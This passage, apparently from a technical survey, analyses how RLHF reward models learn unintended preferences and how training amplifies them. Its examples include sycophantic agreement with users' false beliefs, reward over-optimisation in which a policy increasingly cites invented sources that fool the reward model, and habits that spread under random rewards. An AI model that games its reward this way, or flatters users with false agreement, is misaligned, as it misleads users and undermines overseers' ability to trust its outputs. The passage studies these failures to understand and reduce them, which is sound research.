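Testing pairs of answers that differ in one feature is the most direct way to measure a reward gap, but somebody has to write the pairs for every feature of interest. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, estimated the gaps for many features at once from existing data. They used a public dataset from Anthropic with about 160,800 comparisons, meant to make models more helpful and less harmful. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every text for 19 features, including the two intended ones and 17 others such as eloquence and positive tone. The researchers then fitted the reward model's scores to the equation

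score = baseline for the prompt + sum of the imprints of all features present + error.

A feature's imprint is the number of points it adds when all other labelled features stay the same, so the imprint estimates the reward gap.

The researchers compared two versions of an open-source reward model, one trained on other datasets and one trained on those plus Anthropic's. The extra training raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09, as intended. It lowered the imprint of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81, still more than a third of the imprint of harmlessness. The preference for eloquence was already there before the reward model was trained on Anthropic's dataset. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) raises the possibility that some preferences come from the language model on which developers build the reward model.

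After training, the reward model still disagreed with the human choice in 26% of the comparisons. Some of these disagreements may be due to poor human ratings. Where the model had disagreed with the human choice both before and after the extra training, GPT-4 Turbo's labels supported the human choice only 34% of the time.

The method shares a weakness with reward models. If two features nearly always appear together, a regression can't separate their effects on the score, and if nobody labeled one of them, the regression may attribute the whole effect to the other. In a longer version of the paper, Revel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that they had no systematic way of finding unintended features and that some labels changed when a different language model assigned them.

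In a further test, a language model rewrote 1% of the comparisons in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features tracked, only positive tone had a statistically significant effect. When the winning answer became less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the losing answer rose by 13%. This effect is small, but it was measured by changing the text rather than by finding a correlation in existing data.

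Newer reward models have similar problems. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality ones and found persistent biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence. Scores also depended on the order of the answers and on whether an answer resembled a particular model's style. *SteerRM* (2026) cites results from RM-Bench, a test that controls for style, in which many reward models did little better than chance on the hardest questions.

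All of these tests require somebody to guess what the reward model might have learned. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program intended to automate the guessing by searching comparisons for features that predict the winning answer. In the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models, it found a type of apologetic refusal that appeared only in winning answers. In the benchmark's factual questions, markdown headers predicted the winner. The program searched only the comparisons, so its results show what a reward model could learn from such data, which may differ from what any existing model has learned.

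*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to split the reward model's internal activity into many separate features. A language model then describes each feature based on the texts that activate it. The features found include one for structured, analytical content and another for ethical considerations such as privacy.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) proposes explanations for a reward model's choices and tests them by editing the answers. To find biases, it starts with 50 comparisons and keeps an explanation only if the edits support it and the reward model's choice differed from the human's. The second condition helps to find features that the reward model credits by mistake. But it would probably miss many features that raters themselves favour, such as copying in the 2019 summaries, because the reward model's choices usually match the raters' in those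 cases.

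## How optimisation enlarges a small preference

Training against a reward model can turn a slight preference among raters into a prominent habit within a single round. Suppose raters choose the answer with a certain feature in 55% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers. That is 11 times in 20 instead of 10, a difference that a rater would probably never notice.

A reward model that reproduces the 55% preference has a reward gap of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the feature by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. If the reference model uses the feature in 10% of its answers, the trained policy uses it in about 45%.

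### What the KL penalty holds back

The table compares this feature with one that developers do want, such as accuracy, which wins 75% of comparisons and has a gap of 1.1. Both features initially appear in 10% of answers.

| β | Share of answers with the 55% feature | Share of answers with the 75% feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 23% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 45% | Over 99.9% |
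| 0.05 | 86% | Over 99.9% |

When β is 1, training multiplies the odds of a feature by the ratio in which raters preferred it, which is 11 to 9 for the weaker preference. When β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds by that ratio to the tenth power. A positive gap raises the odds at any value of β, and a penalty strong enough to keep the weakly preferred feature near 10% also blocks most of the improvement developers want.

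Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.05 makes the wanted feature less than 4 percentage points more common, because it is already almost universal, but raises the frequency of the other feature from 23% to 86%. Once strongly preferred features are almost universal, further optimisation mostly makes weakly preferred ones more common.

As in the reversed GPT-2 run, the KL penalty does little to stop a feature already present in the reference model's answers from becoming more common. Raising a feature's frequency from 10% to 45% of answers, with everything else unchanged, uses only 0.41 of the 10 nats of KL divergence that Ziegler and colleagues allowed in their main sentiment runs.

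In practice, other qualities also use up that allowance. Suppose they give the reference model's scores a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Reaching the optimum at β = 0.1 would then take about 50 nats, far more than most developers would allow. A controller that held the divergence at 10 nats would settle at a β of about 0.22, and the 55% feature would appear in 21% of answers instead of 45%, which is still double its original share.

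### Keeping the best of N answers

Best-of-N sampling can enlarge a preference without changing the model at all. How much it does so depends on what else affects the scores.

If the answers are otherwise equal, one with the preferred feature always scores highest, however small its advantage. The final answer then lacks the feature only if all N samples lack it. If each sample has a 10% chance of having the feature, the final answer has it with probability 1 − 0.9^N. But if other qualities spread the scores with a standard deviation of 1, an advantage of 0.2 rarely changes which answer scores highest.

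| Answers sampled | Share with the feature, answers otherwise equal | Share with the feature, other qualities vary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 12% |
| 16 | 81% | 13.5% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 15% |

Small preferences matter most when the candidate answers are about equally good, for example on easy questions that the model nearly always answers correctly. A feature also spreads faster if it tends to accompany better answers, as "AI" did in Hahm and colleagues' experiments.

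### The sycophancy theorem

Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia worked out when this kind of amplification occurs in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. In the notation used here, their theorem for the optimal policy is

change in the share of agreeing answers = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z,

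where Z is the average of exp(r/β), and the reference model's answers to the prompt supply both the covariance and the average. The covariance is positive if agreeing answers tend to have higher values of exp(r/β) than the rest. Sycophancy then rises, and if the covariance is negative, it falls.

Because A is either 0 or 1, the formula simplifies. If a fraction p of the reference model's answers agree, the change is

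p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among agreeing answers and m₀ is the average among correcting ones. For the 55% feature, p is 0.1 and m₁ is 7.4 times m₀, so the formula gives a rise of 35 percentage points, the same as the calculation above.

Shapira and colleagues point out that if the reference model answers almost the same way whatever the user believes, p(1 − p) is close to zero and there is little to amplify. This limits amplification only when optimisation is weak, because a large enough gap or a small enough β can still make a rare behaviour dominant, as in the reversed GPT-2 run.

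When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change is approximately

p(1 − p) × (average score of agreeing answers − average score of correcting answers) / β.

This gives the mean-gap condition: under weak optimisation, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones.

### From biased comparisons to a reward gap

The gap comes from pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If the Bradley-Terry model describes raters' choices exactly and the reward model has unlimited data, the mean gap equals the average over these pairs of the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer. If P is 55% for every pair, the mean gap is 0.2.

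Agreement can win most comparisons and still have a negative gap. Suppose nine in ten correcting answers lose to an agreeing answer 60% of the time, while the remaining tenth win 99% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of mixed comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are about −0.09, because the best tenth of correcting answers lower the average more than the other nine tenths raise it.

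Real choices never fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so Shapira and colleagues also prove a weaker result that allows for error. If every probability lies between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted probabilities are wrong by ε on average, the gap is at least the average log-odds minus ε/(δ(1 − δ)). With δ at 0.1, an average log-odds of 0.2 guarantees a positive gap only if the average error is below 1.8 percentage points. Small biases may well produce a positive gap despite larger errors, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

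Raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second explanation is right, reward models should be more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers, but the researchers have not tested this conjecture.

### What the sycophancy experiments found

To measure how often reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers used factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The correcting answers had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing answers did on roughly 30–40%.

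The researchers then separated the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N sampling. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative gap. This result was partly built in, because they used the same reward model to measure the gap and to select the answers. But they had measured the gap on a different model's answers, so the result suggests that a gap found in one model's answers can predict how another model's answers will change.

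The model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it, as the theory would predict if the positive gaps outweighed the negative ones. This comparison is less informative than the best-of-N test because RLHF changes many things at once. The scoring test is limited because its answers were written on request, while the theorem concerns the answers a reference model gives by itself, and the two kinds of answer may differ in quality.

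### Why the argument covers other features

The proof also applies to features other than agreement. If A marks answers that contain a list, a compliment or a particular word, the same formula gives the change in their share. For the share to rise, the reference model has to produce answers both with and without the feature, and those with it need a higher average value of exp(r/β). The result is the same whether the higher scores come from raters' taste, from the reward model crediting the wrong feature, or from a real link between the feature and quality.

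Adding raters doesn't remove a bias they all share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this argument to raters under prolonged stress, who they suggest might come to prefer answers that give strong, immediate emotional validation. Effects of mood that varied from rater to rater would average out, but a shift they all shared would not. The paper proposes tests for this effect but has no data showing that it occurs.

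### When the score rises and quality falls

Over-optimisation can happen even if the reward model is right about nearly all of the reference model's answers.

Suppose half of the reference model's answers are weak, 49% are sound and 1% cite an impressive source that doesn't exist. Their true quality is 0, 1 and −1 respectively. The reward model scores the weak and sound answers correctly, but the invented sources fool it into giving a score of 2. The optimal policy then changes as follows:

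| β | Answers with invented sources | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 1.01 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | 52% | 1.51 | −0.05 |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 2.00 | −1.00 |

At first, training mostly replaces weak answers with sound ones, so score and quality rise together. Later, it replaces sound answers with fraudulent ones. The average score rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect the change.

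The historical source for this pattern in RLHF is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed that optimising against an imperfect reward model can lower true performance and derived scaling laws for the effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also cite later work by Rafailov and colleagues, who found related problems in methods that train directly on comparisons. The repeated rounds that Wolf and colleagues ran in 2025 reduced the problem but did not remove it.

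The sycophancy theorem also implies that tests after light training can mislead. Suppose half of the reference model's answers agree with the user and half correct them. All the corrections score 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the rest score 3. Agreeing answers have the lower average score, and under light training, with β at 2, their share falls from 50% to 45%. Under heavier training, with β at 0.5, the few agreeing answers that score 3 become much more common, and the total share of agreeing answers rises to 85%. A developer who sees sycophancy fall early in training therefore can't assume it will keep falling.

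### Habits that grow under random rewards

In the process described so far, a feature spreads only if responses containing it score higher. Some experiments suggest that the training algorithm can also strengthen a model's habits when the reward carries no information. These experiments used reinforcement learning on maths problems, where a program normally rewards correct answers. They didn't involve human raters or a reward model trained on comparisons.

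Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with rewards decided by a coin flip. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it by 29.1 points.

The model already often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65.0% to as much as 95.6%. Before training, 60.9% of answers with code were right, compared with 35.0% of those without it according to the paper's table, or 28.0% according to its introduction. Making the model start each answer with a statement that it would use Python raised its accuracy by 15 points, so the increased use of code could plausibly account for much of the improvement under random rewards.

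Other models' answers were less accurate when they included code. A version of OLMo2-7B wrote code in 98% of its answers, and 21% of those were correct, compared with 40% of its answers without code. Shao and colleagues found that Llama and OLMo models usually gained little or nothing from uninformative rewards, and some got worse.

With a random reward, answers with code have the same expected reward as answers without it. The gap is zero, so exp(0/β) is 1 and the ideal optimum is the reference model. Any change must come from chance or from the way the algorithm approaches that optimum.

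The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same question, and divides the difference by the standard deviation. The results set the direction of each update, and under random rewards they average zero. But GRPO also clips its updates, which removes the incentive to raise a token's probability beyond a set multiple of its old value, often 1.2. A token at 50% can reach 60% before this happens, while one at 1% can reach only 1.2%. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping therefore favours what the model already tends to do.

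When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways, the runs did not reproduce the rise in code and accuracy over 650 steps. Other runs without clipping went up or down by chance. Their original abstract left the mechanism open, but their February 2026 revision named clipping as the explanation. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also attribute the effect to shortcuts such as clipping. In their experiments, algorithms that follow an unbiased estimate of the reward's gradient left performance unchanged under random rewards.

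Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping causes the gains in accuracy. In their runs with the same model, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But they found that clipping made the policy concentrate on fewer answers, and that removing it made the policy more varied. This supports the claim that clipping can strengthen existing tendencies, but not that it improves answers. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the narrowing to the upper limit on probability ratios and finds that the lower limit has the opposite effect, so the net effect depends on how developers set the two limits.

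Another explanation is that the model had seen the test questions before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to this contamination. Contamination can't explain every case, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems.

One experiment compared two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pre-training and one from slightly later, by training both on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, its own accuracy rose by 13.7 points on average, while the earlier version's rose by 2.9. The effect of an uninformative reward therefore depends on what the model has already learned, as well as on the answers it sees. The effect also varied erratically across twelve checkpoints from the later stage of training, where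 the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8 and exceeded 10 points at only three.

GRPO can favour common answers even when the reward is informative. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained models to prove theorems and found that GRPO reinforced proofs the models were already likely to write while neglecting rare ones. If RLHF has a similar bias, a common habit could spread without any preference for it in the ratings. The KL penalty should resist this, but Chen and colleagues set it to zero in their experiments.

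## When people rate the trained model's outputs

One round of training can turn a slight preference into a common habit. If the developer collects the next ratings on the trained policy's answers, the habit changes which answers raters compare. The new comparisons may expose a mistake in the old reward model, or they may leave it in place and the next round will start from a more extreme policy.

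The reward model in the earlier example gives weak answers 0 points, sound answers 1 and answers with invented sources 2. These make up 50%, 49% and 1% of the reference model's output. When a feature has share p, the chance that exactly one of two answers has it is 2p(1 − p), so about 20 in 1,000 comparisons of the reference model's answers pair an answer that has an invented source with one that doesn't. Training with β at 0.25 multiplies the relative frequencies of the three kinds by 1, 55 and 2,981. The policy then invents sources in 52% of its answers, and about 500 in 1,000 comparisons are mixed in this way. Because training has made the answers that the old reward model overrated more common, the next reward model has 25 times as much evidence against invented sources if raters check them.

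Developers adopted repeated rounds largely for this reason. Wolf and colleagues trace the practice to Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who found in 2022 that their reward models were unreliable for high-scoring answers because the training data contained too few of them. Having people rate a better policy's outputs supplied more of these answers.

With β at 0.1, however, the policy invents sources in 99.8% of its answers, and only about 4 comparisons in 1,000 include an honest answer. In the rest, raters can only choose the better of two answers with the same fault. They also can't see from a comparison that last month's answers were different. The drift then becomes the baseline for the new ratings, and if raters don't check sources, even the few mixed comparisons may reinforce it.

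### Five rounds of the loop

Suppose a policy uses some feature in 2% of its answers and the reward gap is 0.69 times β, so that one round of training doubles the odds of an answer using the feature. The first round raises the share to 3.9%.

If the gap is the same in every round, the share stays at 3.9% when each round restarts from the original reference model. If each round instead starts from the latest policy, with the KL penalty measured against that policy, the share rises to 7.5%, 14%, 25% and 40% over the next four rounds, and to 95% by the tenth.

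In general, continued training through n rounds with gaps g₁ to gₙ gives

odds = original odds × exp((g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / β).

If the gap is constant, n rounds have the same effect as one round with β divided by n, so five rounds at a β of 0.5 restrain the feature no better than one round at 0.1. This doesn't show up in the KL penalty, because the penalty in each round is measured only from the start of that round. When the feature goes from 2% to 40% in five rounds, no round moves the policy more than 0.06 nats and the five moves add up to 0.14, but the final policy is 0.89 nats from the original model.

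A developer could also start training from the latest policy but keep measuring the penalty against the original model. The optimum is then the same as with a restart, but a run that stops before reaching it may produce a different policy.

### When the gap changes as the habit spreads

So far the gap has stayed constant. Now suppose that raters tire of the feature. They like it while it is rare, stop caring once 20% of answers have it, and object to it beyond that. The gap then falls linearly as the share of answers with the feature grows, reaching zero at 20%. The gap could instead rise with the share at the same rate. The table compares these two cases with the two constant-gap cases. In all four, the first round doubles the odds.

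| Round | Restart, constant gap | Continue, constant gap | Continue, gap shrinks | Continue, gap grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 7.5% | 7.0% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 14% | 11% | 18% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 25% | 15% | 45% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 40% | 18% | 90% |

With the shrinking gap, the share settles at 20%. Under continued training, the share can settle only at 0%, at 100%, or where the gap is zero. It settles where the gap is zero only if the gap falls as the share rises. If the gap rose instead, a small increase in the share would make the gap positive and push the share up further.

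Even a corrective loop can fail to settle, because raters respond to the previous round's policy and their correction comes one round late. With the same tiring raters but a β one quarter as large, each round overcorrects the one before. The share goes to 25%, 14%, 29%, 9% and 35% over five rounds, then alternates between about 5% and 35%.

Restarting makes the loop much weaker. The share settles at 3.7% when the gap shrinks and at 4.3% when it grows. But if the gap grows steeply enough, restarting doesn't always keep the share low. When the gap grows 2.6 times as fast as in the table, there are two stable outcomes. The share settles between 5% and 6% if it starts below about 20%, but climbs above 99% once it has passed that level, because ratings of a policy full of the feature produce a gap large enough to recreate such a policy from the original model.

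### When the policy affects who rates it

A gap can grow without any rater's taste changing if the policy's outputs affect who gives the ratings. Suppose half of a model's users choose the answer with some feature 60% of the time, and the other half choose it 40% of the time. Together they choose it in 50% of comparisons, so the gap is zero. If the model's answers attract more of the first group until it makes up 70% of the raters, they and the remaining raters together choose the answer with the feature in 54% of comparisons, and the gap becomes 0.16. If the first group makes up 90%, that rises to 58% and the gap to 0.32. With β at 0.2, those gaps multiply the odds by 2.2 and 5.

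*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) proposes a political version of this loop, in which people choose the model that suits their politics, the model learns from them, and its answers attract more people like them. As evidence for the first step, the paper cites an earlier experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid participants for accurate answers.

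To test the second link, they trained two copies of each model on synthetic feedback based on American survey data. One copy learned from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from the reverse. They gave both copies 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ widely. Over five runs per model, the two copies disagreed on an average of 40.9% of questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. In every run, the copy trained on the mostly Democratic audience chose the more Democratic answers on average.

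Some of this disagreement could be noise, since the main experiment had no pairs of models trained on the same audience. A smaller test with Qwen2.5-0.5B suggests that noise explains little of it. Two copies of the model disagreed on 31.9% of questions when they had separate audiences, but on only 3.8% when both learned from the whole population. Disagreement between copies also rose with the number of synthetic users rating each question, from 20.6% with 10 users to 32.9% with 50. Each condition was run only once.

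They tested the full loop only in simulation, with artificial users whose choices were modeled on the earlier experiment. The 90/10 audiences were deliberately extreme, and it is still unknown whether real models will come to differ enough to change who uses them. The mechanism also applies mainly to feedback from a product's own users, because raters whom a vendor recruits and pays don't leave when the model's politics change.

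### Does retraining settle down?

Loops like these are the subject of performative prediction, the study of predictions that change the outcomes they predict. For example, a website that expects people to watch a video for a long time may show it more prominently, which makes them watch it for longer. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses what happens when developers keep retraining on data that their own model has influenced. In the simplest case, each round gives

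new prediction = (a × quality + b × current prediction) / (1 + d).

Quality is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, and a is its weight. The number b measures how strongly the current prediction affects the outcome, and d is the strength of a penalty that pulls every prediction towards zero. The predictions settle only if b is between −(1 + d) and 1 + d, in which case they approach a × quality / (1 + d − b).

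With a and quality both at 1 and no penalty, a b of 0.5 leads to a prediction of 2, twice what quality alone would justify. A b of 1.2 makes the predictions grow without limit, but a penalty of 0.5 stops them at 3.3. A strongly negative b makes them swing back and forth by growing amounts, much as the tiring raters did when β was small.

Hardt concludes, optimistically, that if b is the same for every item, a large enough penalty makes the final predictions proportional to quality, however strong the model's own influence. But when b varies, the predictions can rank items in the wrong order. Without a penalty, the prediction for a video with quality 1 and a b of 0.2 settles at 1.25, while the prediction for a worse video with quality 0.5 and a b of 0.8 settles at 2.5. A penalty of 0.5 restores the right order, with predictions of 0.77 and 0.71.

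These results concern predictions rather than policies, so they apply to RLHF by analogy. A KL penalty against the original reference model acts like Hardt's penalty because it pulls the policy towards the same point in every round, whereas a penalty against the latest policy pulls towards a point that moves with the policy. A stable result also may not be the one developers want. If people sincerely enjoy compliments, that taste is as stable as their liking for accuracy, and the model will keep learning to satisfy it each time it is retrained.

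Wolf and colleagues apply the same theory to reward models. A reward model is performatively stable if training a policy on it, rating that policy's answers and refitting the reward model would produce the same reward model. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches such a point under certain conditions, including that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. RLHF generally violates this condition. With β at 0.0001, the value Wolf and colleagues used, adding 0.001 points to the reward gap would multiply a feature's odds at the optimum by about 22,000. Repeated rounds may still reach a stable point, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

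Raters' tastes may also drift towards whatever the model writes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies this possibility without a reward model. In each round, users pick one of several samples, developers retrain the model on the chosen samples, and users' taste moves part of the way towards the new model's average output. When users choose from a large number of samples, one round changes the odds of one output over another by an exponential factor, as RLHF does. Retraining only on chosen samples therefore resembles starting each round of RLHF from the latest policy.

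Wei and colleagues prove that an output with a large enough early lead, both in the model and in users' taste, eventually replaces all the others. They call this "winner lock-in", and almost any output could be the winner. If developers mix enough original data into every round, the system instead reaches the same end point from any start. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) studies the same kind of selection when users disagree, and also treats the original data as a stabilising influence.

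Even when there is only one possible end point, it can be a bad one. In the earlier example, a feature starts at 2% and its odds double in each round, with users' taste held fixed. Its share settles at about 10.5% if half of each round's training data is original, and at about 80% if only a tenth is.

### Four rounds with a rater that is never wrong

Wolf and colleagues took the instructions for their experiment from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for simulating RLHF. In each of four rounds, a 410-million-parameter policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions. The seven-billion-parameter reward model that stood in for human raters picked the better answer, and a much smaller reward model, with 70 million parameters in the main runs, learned from those picks. The policy then trained for 6,000 steps. For most set-ups, the researchers repeated all four rounds with eight random seeds.

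The simulated rater's scores counted as the truth, so the researchers could track true quality as the policy moved away from its starting point. In the first round, the average true score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. In the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model kept a positive score even at that distance. By then, new ratings had corrected many of the errors that the first policy exploited. A distance of 200 nats is a severe test, since Ziegler and colleagues aimed for only 10 nats in their main sentiment runs.

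The researchers compared three ways of using comparisons from different rounds: keeping only the latest round's, pooling them all, and sampling from all rounds while keeping the total no larger than one round's data. Pooling had its largest advantage between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, however, the pooled dataset was four times as large as the others. The sample also mixed old and new comparisons, but it did only slightly better than the latest batch alone. Most of the benefit of pooling therefore probably came from having more data, rather than from including data on earlier policies.

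They also tried combining the reward models from all rounds by averaging their scores, averaging their weights or taking the lowest score. With small reward models, none of these methods clearly beat using only the latest one. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score came close to the results of pooling.

Runs that continued from the latest policy each round over-optimised again in the second round, and their average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Policies that used the same kind of sampled data but restarted each round kept improving. In the continued runs, the KL penalty applied only to the change made in each round, so the total distance from the original model kept growing, as in the five-round calculation.

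The continued policies had also lost much of their variety. Reinforcement learning can only raise the probability of answers that the policy sometimes produces, so a better reward model may no longer help a policy that has stopped producing good alternatives. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its trained policy improved results on average, but did not rescue the runs that had over-optimised most.

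More rounds or more data might have removed the over-optimisation that remained after the fourth round, but comparisons also don't record how much better the winner was, and no amount of data can fix that. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) proves that training only on comparisons can therefore leave a model far from the best one available, even if the comparisons are unlimited, free of noise and collected online. Suppose a habit slightly improves nine answers in ten and ruins the tenth, and the policy can't tell in advance which answers the habit will ruin. The habit wins 90% of comparisons in every round, so fresh ratings keep supporting it even though it does more harm than good.

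### How raters lose the chance to object

As in the reversed GPT-2 run, mixed comparisons, where only one answer has the feature, become rare as the feature's share approaches 100%. Once every answer has it, raters' choices no longer affect the feature's reward gap (loss of contrast).

The gap becomes hard to measure long before the last mixed comparison disappears. Suppose a batch has 5,000 comparisons and raters choose the answer with the feature in 55% of the mixed ones, which corresponds to a gap of 0.2.

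| Share of answers with the feature | Mixed comparisons | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 196 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 2,500 | 0.04 |
| 99% | 99 | 0.20 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 0.64 |

When 99% of outputs have the habit, the error is as large as the gap. With β at 0.1, an error of 0.2 can multiply or divide the odds by about 7. If a developer trains each reward model only on the latest batch, what happens to a nearly universal habit then depends largely on chance.

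Pooling batches keeps the earlier comparisons, in which the feature was less common, but it also makes the reward model slow to reflect changes in raters' preferences. Suppose the first batch has 5,000 comparisons of answers that have the feature 10% of the time. Of these, 900 are mixed, meaning only one of the two answers has the feature, and raters choose that answer in 495. Training then raises the share of answers with the feature to 99% and holds it there. Raters grow tired of the feature and reject it in 60% of mixed comparisons, but each new batch of 5,000 contains only 99 of those. It takes five such batches before answers without the feature win most of the mixed comparisons in the pooled data.

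Showing people the new policy's answers beside those of an older one can restore contrast. Ziegler and colleagues made such comparisons to track their policies' progress. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applies a related idea to models that rate their own answers. It builds the winning and losing sides of each comparison from future and past versions of the model, instead of taking both from the current one. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model judges answers, this method had a length-adjusted win rate of 20.5%, compared with 17.0% for one round of ordinary self-rewarding.

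Pairing old answers with new ones to correct a habit can reinforce it instead. Raters may prefer the newer answer because training has made it more accurate. If that answer also shows the habit and the older one doesn't, the reward model may learn to reward the habit. Comparing answers with and without the habit helps only if they are otherwise about equally good.

### Five rounds with the word "AI"

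Hahm and colleagues observed loss of contrast directly when they extended their experiment with the word "AI" to five rounds. They began with the policy whose better answers tended to contain the word. After each round, they collected comparisons of the best-performing trained policy's answers to 2,560 new prompts, in the same way as before, and fitted a new reward model to the pooled data. Each round of reinforcement learning restarted from the initial policy.

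In the second and third rounds, the word spread towards 100% of answers about as quickly as in the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth round and increased much less in the fifth. But answer quality, measured by how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's answers to the initial policy's, also improved more slowly in the fifth round. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between removing the habit and improving the answers.

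They attribute the slowdown to the changing mix of comparisons. The policy that generated the answers for each new batch wrote "AI" in nearly all of them, so in most new pairs both answers contained the word.

| Round | Comparisons in the pool | Word only in the winner | Word in both | Word only in the loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,120 | 41.21% | 3.12% | 0.12% |
| 2 | 7,680 | 28.52% | 34.38% | 0.08% |
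| 3 | 10,240 | 22.48% | 49.69% | 0.06% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 18.32% | 59.41% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 15,360 | 16.88% | 64.52% | 0.04% |

The number of pairs with the word only in the winner rose from about 2,110 in the first round to about 2,590 by the fifth, while the number with the word only in the loser stayed at around six, so raters had not begun to reject the word. The percentages fell because the developers had added thousands of comparisons that gave no information about it.

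In theory, those additions should not have weakened the reward model's preference for the word. The best-fitting gap depends only on the mixed pairs, and these favoured the word as strongly in the fifth round as in the first. In practice, the additions could have weakened the preference in at least two ways. Developers stop training a reward model long before it fits perfectly, so a pattern found in a smaller share of the data may have less influence. The new pairs may also have taught the reward model other signs of quality, which would make it rely less on the word.

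The second possibility can't be the whole explanation, because a reward model that rewarded only quality would still have made "AI" more common. Each round restarted from the initial policy, whose better answers tended to contain the word, and in best-of-N sampling it had become more common even with reward models that penalized it. A more likely reason is that the fifth reward model had become worse at telling the initial policy's good answers from its bad ones. By then, only a third of its comparisons came from that policy. The rest came from trained policies, whose answers were mostly good and mostly contained the word. This would explain why the word's frequency and the quality of the answers both rose more slowly, although Hahm and colleagues did not test this explanation.

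The four later batches contained roughly 480 pairs in which only one answer had the word, and raters preferred that answer nearly every time. A developer who tracked only how often the word appeared might still conclude in the fifth round that the ratings had corrected the habit.

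## When the model's outputs are reused as training examples

A habit can also return through training examples, without anyone rating the model's answers again. Developers save some of the answers that a policy writes during reinforcement learning (its rollouts) and train a later model to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT minimises the average of −log π(y) over the examples y. The best policy therefore reproduces the frequencies in the examples, so if 5% of them mention goblins, 5% of its answers will too.

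Unlike a preference comparison, a training example has no rejected alternative. If the example opens with a compliment, the model learns the compliment along with the rest of the answer, and a person can object only by reading the example before training.

### Copying and selection

If a developer trains each new model on a random sample of the previous model's answers, the share of answers with a given feature stays the same on average and changes only by chance. For a feature in 20% of answers, the standard error is 7 percentage points with a sample of 30 answers and 1.3 with a sample of 1,000. If the developer repeats this process indefinitely without adding other data, the share eventually drifts to 0% or 100%. The chance of reaching 100% equals the starting share, so a feature found in 2% of answers has a 98% chance of disappearing.

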